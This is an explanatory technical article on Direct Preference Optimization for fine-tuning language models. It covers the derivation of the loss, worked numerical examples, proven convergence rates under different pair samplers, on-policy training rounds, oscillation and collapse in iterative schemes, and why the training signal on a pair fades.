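# How fast Direct Preference Optimization converges, and how it fails

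## What DPO optimizes and how one training step works

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train on such comparisons. DPO needs no separate model to score answers, and in its original form the model being trained writes no new text during training.

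### Policies and preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of about 0.3, the response has a log-probability of about −120.

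Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce good example responses. Somebody has to write those examples, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. DPO therefore trains on *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that most DPO training now uses preference labels from a strong language model rather than from people.

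### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins by fitting a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Developers fit the reward model by making the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

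In the second stage they optimize the language model against the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without that penalty, the policy could drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

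Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. Instead, they sample responses, score them and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also needs a "critic" model to estimate expected reward, which adds to the computation and memory required (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

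### From that objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact analytical solution to the second-stage objective. The derivation takes four steps, and Lambert writes out the algebra line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

1. **Solve for the best policy.** Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalized denominator, minus a term $\log Z(x)$ that no choice of policy can alter. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

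$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds against another response by $e^2$, about 7.4. Computing the formula directly is infeasible for a language model because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response.

2. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

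$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

3. **Substitute into Bradley-Terry.** The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels, and the incomputable sum disappears.

4. **Write down the loss.** Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and make the observed preferences as probable as possible:

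$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an *implicit reward*, which is beta times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for a response. Their difference is the *reward margin*, $m$. It equals beta times the *log-ratio gain*, which is how much larger the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected response is under the trained model than under the reference model. The loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

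Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the rewriting loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward. The match with RLHF assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real networks, trained on a finite set of pairs, meet those conditions only roughly.

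### One step on one pair

A training step takes a batch of pairs and needs four log-probabilities for each: both responses under the trained model, and both under the reference model. The reference values never change, so developers can compute them once in advance, which by Lambert's estimate halves peak memory use. The parameters then move against the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

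The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, toward a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's contribution to the update. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and near 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

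In a hypothetical example with β = 0.1, the preferred and rejected responses are each about 100 tokens long. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, so it favors the rejected response.

| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Log-ratio gain | Reward margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
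| Start of training | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −110 | −120 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Both down, rejected further | −130 | −140 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

At the start, the trained model is a copy of the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of log 2 and a weight of one half, regardless of which response the reference model gives the higher probability. Once the gap has grown by 20, the weight is less than a quarter of its starting value. A gain of 20 changes the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about 485 million, but over 100 tokens the change per token is modest. In the middle row, each token of the preferred response has become about 10% likelier on average. If the gap had moved by 20 in the wrong direction, the loss would be 2.127 and the weight 0.881.

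The last two rows have the same loss, even though the preferred response in the bottom row is about 22,000 times less likely than when training began. This is because DPO's loss constrains only the gap between the two responses. It has no term for how likely either one is on its own, or for any response outside the pair.

Beta acts as the KL penalty, although the loss contains no KL term. A larger beta reaches the same loss with a smaller move away from the reference model. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for a summarization task, a gain of 4 is enough for a margin of 2. Their default was 0.1, and developers still use it. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on an open model for European Portuguese, gives β = 0.1 for a single pass over 478,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is about 3,700 steps.

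### Offline data, on-policy data and DPO in 2026

*Offline* data are responses that developers collected before training. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The original recipe is offline, but it samples both responses from the reference model where possible, so that the data start out close to the model's own output. Where the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. Even so, a fixed dataset resembles the model's output less and less as the model changes. Online DPO avoids this by generating and judging new pairs during training.

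The Swiss open-model project Apertus used both kinds in 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe online DPO for their model with 8 billion parameters: for each prompt the model wrote 12 responses, a judge model scored them, and the best and worst formed the pair. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone led to short and brittle responses, so the team ran offline DPO first, on 245,898 pairs. Preference training raised the average score on the project's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. (The offline run had a beta of 25, which looks wildly out of line with 0.1. It went with a length-normalized loss, which averages over tokens instead of summing. For responses of 250 tokens the two settings amount to the same thing.)

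DPO's place in the training sequence varies. Apertus applied it after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, one broad and one on research tasks for agents. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO as the preference stage, with the supervised model as the usual reference. DPO seems to be rarer at the frontier. Lambert guesses that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and he regards DPO as a path to a solid model rather than the best one.

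### What "converged" can mean

A claim that DPO converges quickly may refer to the loss, the policy, the ranking of pairs, or the quality of the model's outputs. A run can succeed on one and fail on another.

The loss is the easiest quantity to watch, and it has converged when it stops falling. The loss on a single pair approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so if the labels never conflict, training may never settle at a finite point. A flat curve then means only that the steps have become small.

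When theorists say DPO has converged, they usually mean that the policy is close to the optimum $\pi^*$, and the rates they prove describe how fast that distance shrinks. Outside constructed problems nobody knows $\pi^*$, so nobody can measure the distance. Rafailov and colleagues partly addressed this with a task of writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, ahead even of PPO with access to the true reward. The experiment compared the methods on a small model, GPT-2-large, and did not show how far any of them was from the optimum.

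Practitioners often track whether the model ranks pairs correctly. *ABC-Align* (2026), for example, sets aside 2,000 preference pairs, and its main diagnostic during training is *reward accuracy*, the share of those pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. *Ranking accuracy* is the share in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The two measures can differ. In the worked pair, a log-ratio gain of 6 would make the margin positive, but the rejected response would still be more probable.

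Users care about the model's own output, and evaluating that requires sampling responses and judging them. In a dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. DPO reached its best win rate fairly early, then declined slightly with further training, and they asked whether this was over-optimization. Results also depend on the benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores for an open model family after each of three training stages, which are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 66.2 to 70.7 and on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 69.1 to 78.6, but lowered it from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

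## How fast DPO converges in theory, and how sampling changes the rate

Most of the proven rates at which DPO approaches the optimal policy are either linear or quadratic. Under *linear convergence*, each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. If the error halves each time, it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and each further correct digit takes a little over three steps. The rate is called linear because the number of correct digits grows linearly, even though the error falls exponentially. Under *quadratic convergence*, each step roughly squares the error, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001, and the number of correct digits doubles each time.

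### One free parameter per response

The sharpest convergence rates come from Ruizhe Shi, Runlong Zhou and Simon Du, who analysed DPO in a very simple setting in 2024. Each prompt has a finite list of responses, and each response has its own free parameter. Exponentiating and normalizing the parameters for a prompt gives the policy's probabilities. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and every step uses the exact gradient, which averages over all pairs and both possible outcomes of each comparison.

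The error they track is the true reward difference minus the implicit one, for every pair of responses:

$$\delta(y,y') = \big[r(y)-r(y')\big] - \big[\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The error is zero for all pairs only when the policy equals the optimum $\pi^*$. If training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is initially 0, so no initial error exceeds 1. Dividing δ by β gives the error in the log-odds between two responses. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.001 means the policy's odds are correct to within about 1%.

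The results depend on the *sampler*, the rule that sets how often each pair of responses is compared. The uniform sampler draws both responses uniformly at random. The reward-guided sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the true reward. This favors contrasts between good and bad responses but requires knowing $r$, so the policy-guided sampler uses the current implicit reward instead. After $T$ steps, the largest error is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling, $0.5^{2^T-1}$ with reward-guided sampling and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with policy-guided sampling.

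| Steps | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

The upper bounds guarantee an error of 0.001 after 14 steps with uniform sampling and after 4 with either guided sampler. Shi, Zhou and Du also proved a lower bound by constructing a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly. They needed it to show that uniform sampling is slower, because a better proof might reduce the upper bounds.

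### How the right sampler cancels the linear error

The separation follows from a short calculation. A gradient step changes each implicit reward according to how far the predicted preferences are from the true ones:

$$\hat r(y) \leftarrow \hat r(y) + c\sum_{y''} w(y,y'')\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y'')\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'')\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is how often the sampler picks the pair and $c$ is the step size. Write $a$ for the true reward difference $r(y)-r(y'')$ and δ for the error on that pair. The Taylor expansion of the bracket around $a$ is

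$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(a-\delta) = \sigma'(a)\,\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\xi)\,\delta^2$$

for some $\xi$ between $a-\delta$ and $a$. The correction is thus proportional to the error, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, plus a remainder in the square of the error. The slope differs from pair to pair. If the sampler picks pairs in proportion to $1/\sigma'(a)$, the slope drops out and every pair contributes δ itself. The new error on a pair $(y,y')$ is then the old one minus

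$$c\sum_{y''}\big[\delta(y,y'')-\delta(y',y'')\big] = c\,N\,\delta(y,y')$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. Setting $c = 1/N$ removes the linear term completely and leaves only squares. With rewards in [0,1], the remainder is at most about half the square of the previous largest error, and that gives the 0.5 in the bound.

The required weights split into simple terms because $1/\sigma'(a) = 2 + e^{a} + e^{-a}$. The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The term $e^{a}$ factors into $e^{r(y)}e^{-r(y'')}$, which corresponds to pairs where one response is favored for high reward and the other for low reward. The term $e^{-a}$ corresponds to the same pairs in the opposite order. Together, these terms give the reward-guided mixture. Expanding around the implicit reward difference instead of the true one gives the policy-guided version.

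Take three responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The sigmoid has slope 0.235 for the two pairs that are half a point apart and 0.197 for the pair a full point apart. Under uniform sampling no single step size can cancel both, so some linear error survives each step. (Two responses have only one slope between them, and a well-chosen step size could cancel it. A counterexample therefore needs a third response.)

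The reward-guided sampler compares the extreme pair only about 20% more often than the other pairs, and the practical gain can be small. With a well-chosen fixed step size, uniform sampling reduces the error on the extreme pair from 1 to 0.061, 0.0041 and 0.00024 in three steps. Reward-guided sampling reduces it to 0.13, 0.003 and 0.0000016. Both fall below 0.001 at the third step, so the 14 and 4 steps from the general bounds overstate the difference in this case.

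### Noise, and the tests on language models

Training on sampled responses adds noise to each gradient. The new error is then roughly half the square of the old one, plus the noise, so it cannot fall much below the noise level. Shi, Zhou and Du's guarantee for noisy gradients has the same form and the same limit. This removes much of the benefit of a quadratic rate, since doubling the number of correct digits helps most when the error is already small. Under the general bounds, reaching an error of 0.05 takes six steps with uniform sampling and three with a guided sampler.

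They also tested the idea on language models, using the Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt datasets. Each run had three iterations of generating responses, labelling them and training. Sampling from all possible texts in proportion to an exponentiated reward is infeasible, so they drew responses from the model itself and shifted the sampling by mixing the token scores of the trained and reference models. On Safe-RLHF, the adapted sampler beat ordinary DPO by over 7.4%. They calculated win rates with the same reward model that had labelled the training data, so the comparison shows which method fitted that reward model better, and people might have judged the responses differently. The comparison also measured quality after a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot confirm a quadratic rate.

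### Picking pairs by the size of their error

A sampler can also concentrate on the pairs where the policy is furthest from its target. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the setting of one parameter per response but trains each iteration on sampled pairs. Convergence is still linear, but the paper proves that always choosing the pair with the largest error takes less than half as many expected iterations as uniform sampling to shrink the average error by a given factor, provided that each method uses its best learning rate.

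The rule needs the true reward, and a learned reward model is a risky substitute. In one example from Huang and colleagues' data, the reward model favored a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model favored the right one by 5.5. The apparent error was 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the rule would have given a mislabelled pair high priority. They therefore scored each pair by the size of the reward model's margin minus the size of the language model's margin, regardless of which answer each model favored. The mislabelled pair then scored 0.7, below the average score of 1.3.

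Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score, about 24,000, beat training on a random 40% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, by 2.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. Most of these runs used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The gains were smaller with DPO itself. When Huang and colleagues doubled a set of 10,000 pairs for the smaller model, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 35.4% with selected additions and 35.0% with ordinary ones.

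*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives partly conflicting advice. For a uniform starting policy, it derives a tighter bound when sampling favors pairs whose reward margins are large and agree with the current policy. The model often already ranks these pairs correctly. But the argument compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that this sampling makes training faster. The paper also finds a trade-off between converging quickly and staying close to the reference model.

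### Log-linear policies

In a language model, responses share parameters, so an update on one response changes the probabilities of many others. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses the next simplest case, a log-linear policy. Each prompt and response has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, and the policy is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where the parameter vector θ has length at most $B$. The normalizing sum cancels between the two responses in a pair, so the DPO loss becomes a logistic regression on feature differences.

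Their proof relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that for some constant $C>0$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge C\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest achievable loss. The condition rules out plateaus: wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the gradient has to be large. The other ingredient is smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance. Ignoring the limit on θ, a step of size $1/S$ then lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/2S$. By the condition above, that is at least a fraction $C/S$ of the remaining gap. After $t$ steps at most $(1-C/S)^t$ of the gap is left, which is linear convergence. A further argument converts the gap in loss into a squared distance in parameters, of order

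$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right)^t$$

for $n$ preference pairs.

Taken at face value, this formula implies that a larger beta speeds up training. The constants it omits point the other way. Let $J$ measure how strongly the reference model favors one response over the other within a pair. The smoothness constant in the appendix grows as $e^{2\beta(B+J)}$, while $C$ shrinks exponentially in the same quantity. When $\beta(B+J)$ is large, the fraction of the gap that each step is sure to remove is proportional to

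$$\frac{e^{-12\beta(B+J)}}{\beta n}$$

Suppose $B = 10$ and the reference model assigns equal probability to both responses in every pair, so that $J = 0$. Before dividing by the number of pairs, the full expression is about $5\times10^{-5}$ at β = 0.1 and $2\times10^{-26}$ at β = 0.5, which is too small a guarantee to help in planning a training run.

The exponentials come from the flat ends of the sigmoid. A large beta and a large parameter bound both allow large margins, where the gradient hardly responds to further changes. The exact constants are unreliable because the derivation bounds the gradient away from zero over the whole permitted region, but the gradient is zero at any minimum inside that region. Linear convergence is better supported, because the loss is strongly convex on the bounded region if the feature differences in the data span every direction, and standard theory then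 gives a linear rate. The constant in that rate can also be exponentially small in the largest margin that the bound allows.

### Which responses the data compare

*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate*, a 2025 workshop paper, relates DPO's convergence rate to properties of the dataset. It uses a parameterization closer to that of a real language model, in which the scores of different responses depend on each other, and assumes that the model can represent the true preferences. Under these conditions, gradient descent on a finite sample converges linearly, and the learned reward differences approach the true ones.

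The bound depends partly on the condition number of the matrix of query embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompts. This number is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It is high when the prompts differ mostly along a few directions, and gradient descent then learns slowly along the others.

The bound otherwise depends on the *comparison graph*, which has a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that a judge has compared. The graph's *algebraic connectivity* is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and rises as the pieces become better connected. The maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node, also enters the bound because a response in many comparisons receives a large combined gradient, which limits the safe step size.

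A graph with four responses, A to D, shows the effect. The example again uses one parameter per response, and assumes that the errors are small and the sigmoid has the same slope for every pair. Each gradient step then moves every response's error towards those of its neighbors, so corrections spread along the edges. If judges have compared A with B, B with C, and C with D, the connectivity is 0.59. With the step size set to the inverse of the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, the slowest component of the error takes 37 steps to fall by a factor of 1,000. Adding a comparison of D with A makes the chain a ring, which raises the connectivity to 2 and reduces the number of steps to 10. Comparing all six pairs removes the error in one step. If the judges compared only A with B and C with D, training could not determine how the two halves relate, because the data would contain no information about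 it.

Preference datasets often have just one pair of responses per prompt. The graph for such a prompt has a single edge, and every other possible response is disconnected from it. The model can learn about those other responses only through the parameters that responses share.

### Sampling can also change the destination

In the results so far, sampling affects how fast DPO reaches $\pi^*$ but not which policy it converges to, because the theorists assume that the policy class contains $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops this assumption. Its example has three responses and a policy with a single parameter, too few to match all the reward differences at once. The other conditions are ideal, with unlimited preference data that follow Bradley-Terry and exact minimization of the loss.

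The outcome depends on how often each pair appears. If comparisons between responses 1 and 2 far outnumber the rest, DPO learns the desired reward and moves the parameter the right way. Other proportions move it the wrong way or not at all. A policy that cannot fit every comparison has to trade them off, and the pair counts set the terms of the trade. All three responses are in the data, so full coverage is not enough to guarantee the best policy. (*Coverage* is how well the training responses represent those that a good policy would produce.)

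Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO's possible solutions and its convergence both depend on which responses the sampling distribution can produce and how good they are. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and from experiments on several tasks that the quality of the preferred responses affects performance most, and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. Practitioners often look for pairs with a strong contrast between the two answers, but according to the paper, this works largely because such pairs tend to have better preferred responses. These results are about the trained model's performance, and a dataset that produces a good model need not be the one on which the loss falls fastest.

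### Repeated rounds of on-policy data

Online DPO can improve its coverage as it trains, because each new batch of responses comes from a better model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much this helps for log-linear policies. Each "step" in their analysis is a full round in which the current model writes a batch of response pairs, an ideal judge labels them according to the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO completely minimizes its loss on that batch, with the original model still as the reference.

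They measure coverage by comparing how much the response features vary under the sampling policy and under the target policy. A coverage number $C$ of 1,000 means that, in some direction that matters for the target, the features vary only a thousandth as much under the sampling policy as under the target policy. A larger $C$ means worse coverage, and in the worst case $C$ grows exponentially with $R$, the distance between the starting and target parameters.

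If a learner samples only from the starting model, its coverage of the target does not improve. In the worst case, it needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$, whatever algorithm it uses. On-policy DPO needs a first batch of at least about $C$ pairs, so that the data contain some signal about the target. The next policy is then closer to the target and covers it better, so a batch of the same size gives a smaller error, and the process repeats. The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. In total, on-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, apart from logarithmic factors.

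With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and a target error of 0.01, the offline learner needs about 10 million pairs and the on-policy learner about 250,000, ignoring constants. The on-policy learner loses this advantage if its batches are too small, because its second policy is then not guaranteed to cover the target better than its first. The ignored constants include a factor exponential in $\beta R$, which the analysis bounds by assuming that $\beta$ is about $1/R$.

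The same analysis suggests using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. Kim, Yun and colleagues also designed a sampler that needs only two rounds and does not depend on the starting model's coverage. Half of its pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to spread the response features as evenly as possible. Computing that distribution requires solving an optimization problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which seems impractical for open-ended text. In their language-model experiments, the plain on-policy method beat its offline counterpart and kept improving from round to round.

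### When repeated rounds fail to settle

Some iterative schemes replace the original reference model after each round with the latest policy, which changes the policy they converge to. Each round multiplies the odds by the same reward factor again, so after $K$ perfectly solved rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{K r/\beta}$. If a reward advantage should multiply a response's odds by 7.4, five rounds with a moving reference multiply them by about 22,000. As $K$ grows, the model converges to giving only its highest-reward response. This maximizes expected reward but not the original KL-regularized objective.

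Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied such loops without assuming Bradley-Terry. Most of their theorems concern Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works directly with preference probabilities and has an exact solution. In IPO, a response gains probability according to its average win rate against the sampler's responses. A separate analysis found similar dynamics for DPO.

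Suppose preferences run in a circle: A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. If the current policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 78% of comparisons with the policy's samples, A wins 50% and B wins 22%, so training shifts probability towards C. Once C dominates the samples, B wins most often, and once B dominates, A does. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy can oscillate indefinitely when updates are aggressive and sampling is mostly on-policy.

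Preferences with a clear order can cause the opposite problem. The model learns to sample the best responses more often, which under certain conditions widens their lead in the next round. With strong updates, the policy can collapse onto a few answers. Bradley-Terry preferences are ordered in this way, so collapse does not require unusual preferences. Weaker updates, less on-policy sampling and a more stable reference model can restore convergence, and the paper identifies ranges of settings that guarantee it. These results are compatible with the fast on-policy rates, which assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a fixed reference model.

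Chen and colleagues showed that, for some preferences with a consistent order, the choice of sampling distribution can even make IPO rank the best response in any position except last. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the order stays the same under any sampling distribution.

### Where language models break the assumptions

The most obvious difference is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A language model cannot have a free parameter for each, and uniform sampling would almost never produce a readable sentence. Log-linear policies allow shared parameters, but their features stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning a network changes its internal representations. The loss is then no longer a logistic regression in the parameters, so the convexity that those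 proofs rely on no longer holds.

Computing the exact gradient would require every pair of responses and the true probability of each preference. A real run uses only a small sample of pairs, often just once each. The AMALIA run, for example, used a different batch at each step, so its step count does not correspond directly to $T$ in a bound such as $0.588^T$. Developers also tend to use adaptive optimizers with changing learning rates, while the proofs cover plain gradient descent with a step size that suits the problem.

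The labels also differ between theory and practice. In the exact-gradient theory, when a response wins 70% of its comparisons, 70% of the weight goes toward widening its margin and 30% toward narrowing it, and the two balance at a finite margin. A dataset usually records one winner per pair. When a reward model supplies the labels, as Huang and colleagues point out, the higher-scoring response wins every time, so the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the margin grows.

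## Why the training signal fades

DPO converges quickly in theory, but in practice its updates on a pair weaken as training continues. Both can be true because the proofs assume that the better response sometimes loses, while a typical dataset records only one winner per pair.

Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability $p$. If $m$ is the reward margin of A over B, the average DPO loss on the pair is

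$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss has derivative $\sigma(m)-p$, so it is lowest at $m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This margin is 0.85 if A wins 70% of the time and 4.6 if A wins 99% of the time. If A always wins, no finite margin minimizes the loss. Shi, Zhou and Du kept rewards between 0 and 1, so no response in their analysis wins more than 73% of its comparisons and no target margin exceeds 1. The analyses of log-linear policies limit the length of the parameter vector, which also keeps margins finite. Real training runs with one label per pair usually have neither limit.

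### How long one pair takes

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, reduced DPO to a model with only two possible responses and let the training steps become infinitely small. With consistent labels, the reward margin then follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta^2\sigma(-m) = \frac{\beta^2}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $t$ is training time multiplied by a constant that includes the learning rate. One factor of beta comes from the gradient, and the other converts the log-ratio gain into a reward margin. Rearranging gives $(1+e^m)\,dm = \beta^2\,dt$, and integrating from a margin of 0 gives the time needed to reach any margin:

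$$t = \frac{e^{m} + m - 1}{\beta^2}$$

| Reward margin | Weight on the pair | Loss | Time, in units of 1/β² | Time if the weight stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 57.6 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 408 | 12 |

After the first few points, each extra point of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The margin keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time. The loss is then close to $1/(\beta^2 t)$, so halving it requires doubling the total training time. Under linear convergence, each halving would take the same additional time.

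When judges sometimes disagree, the equation becomes $dm/dt = \beta^2(p-\sigma(m))$. Close to the optimum, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate of $\beta^2p(1-p)$, which is the continuous-time version of linear convergence. This rate falls gradually toward zero as the labels approach unanimity. Reducing a small error by a factor of 1,000 takes a time of about $33/\beta^2$ at $p = 0.7$ and about $700/\beta^2$ at $p = 0.99$.

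### IPO and label noise

IPO, the relative of DPO with an exact solution, has a finite target even when the labels never conflict. Its loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio gain and a fixed target $G$. In Xu and colleagues' scaling, the gain after time $t$ is

$$G\left(1-e^{-t/(2G^2)}\right)$$

With $G = 5$, IPO covers 90% of the distance to its finite target in 115 units of time. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches a gain of 5 in the same time, and its gain then keeps increasing, so IPO is no faster here. IPO's finite target did not lead to a better model either. Xu and colleagues found that IPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points below DPO on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval across three models.

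Wrong labels can also make DPO's margin converge to a finite value. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the average gradient on a pair is the same as if the better response won with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The margin therefore settles at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the few large gradients from wrong labels balance the many small gradients from correct ones. In IPO, label noise lowers the target margin to $(1-2\varepsilon)G$ without changing the speed of convergence.

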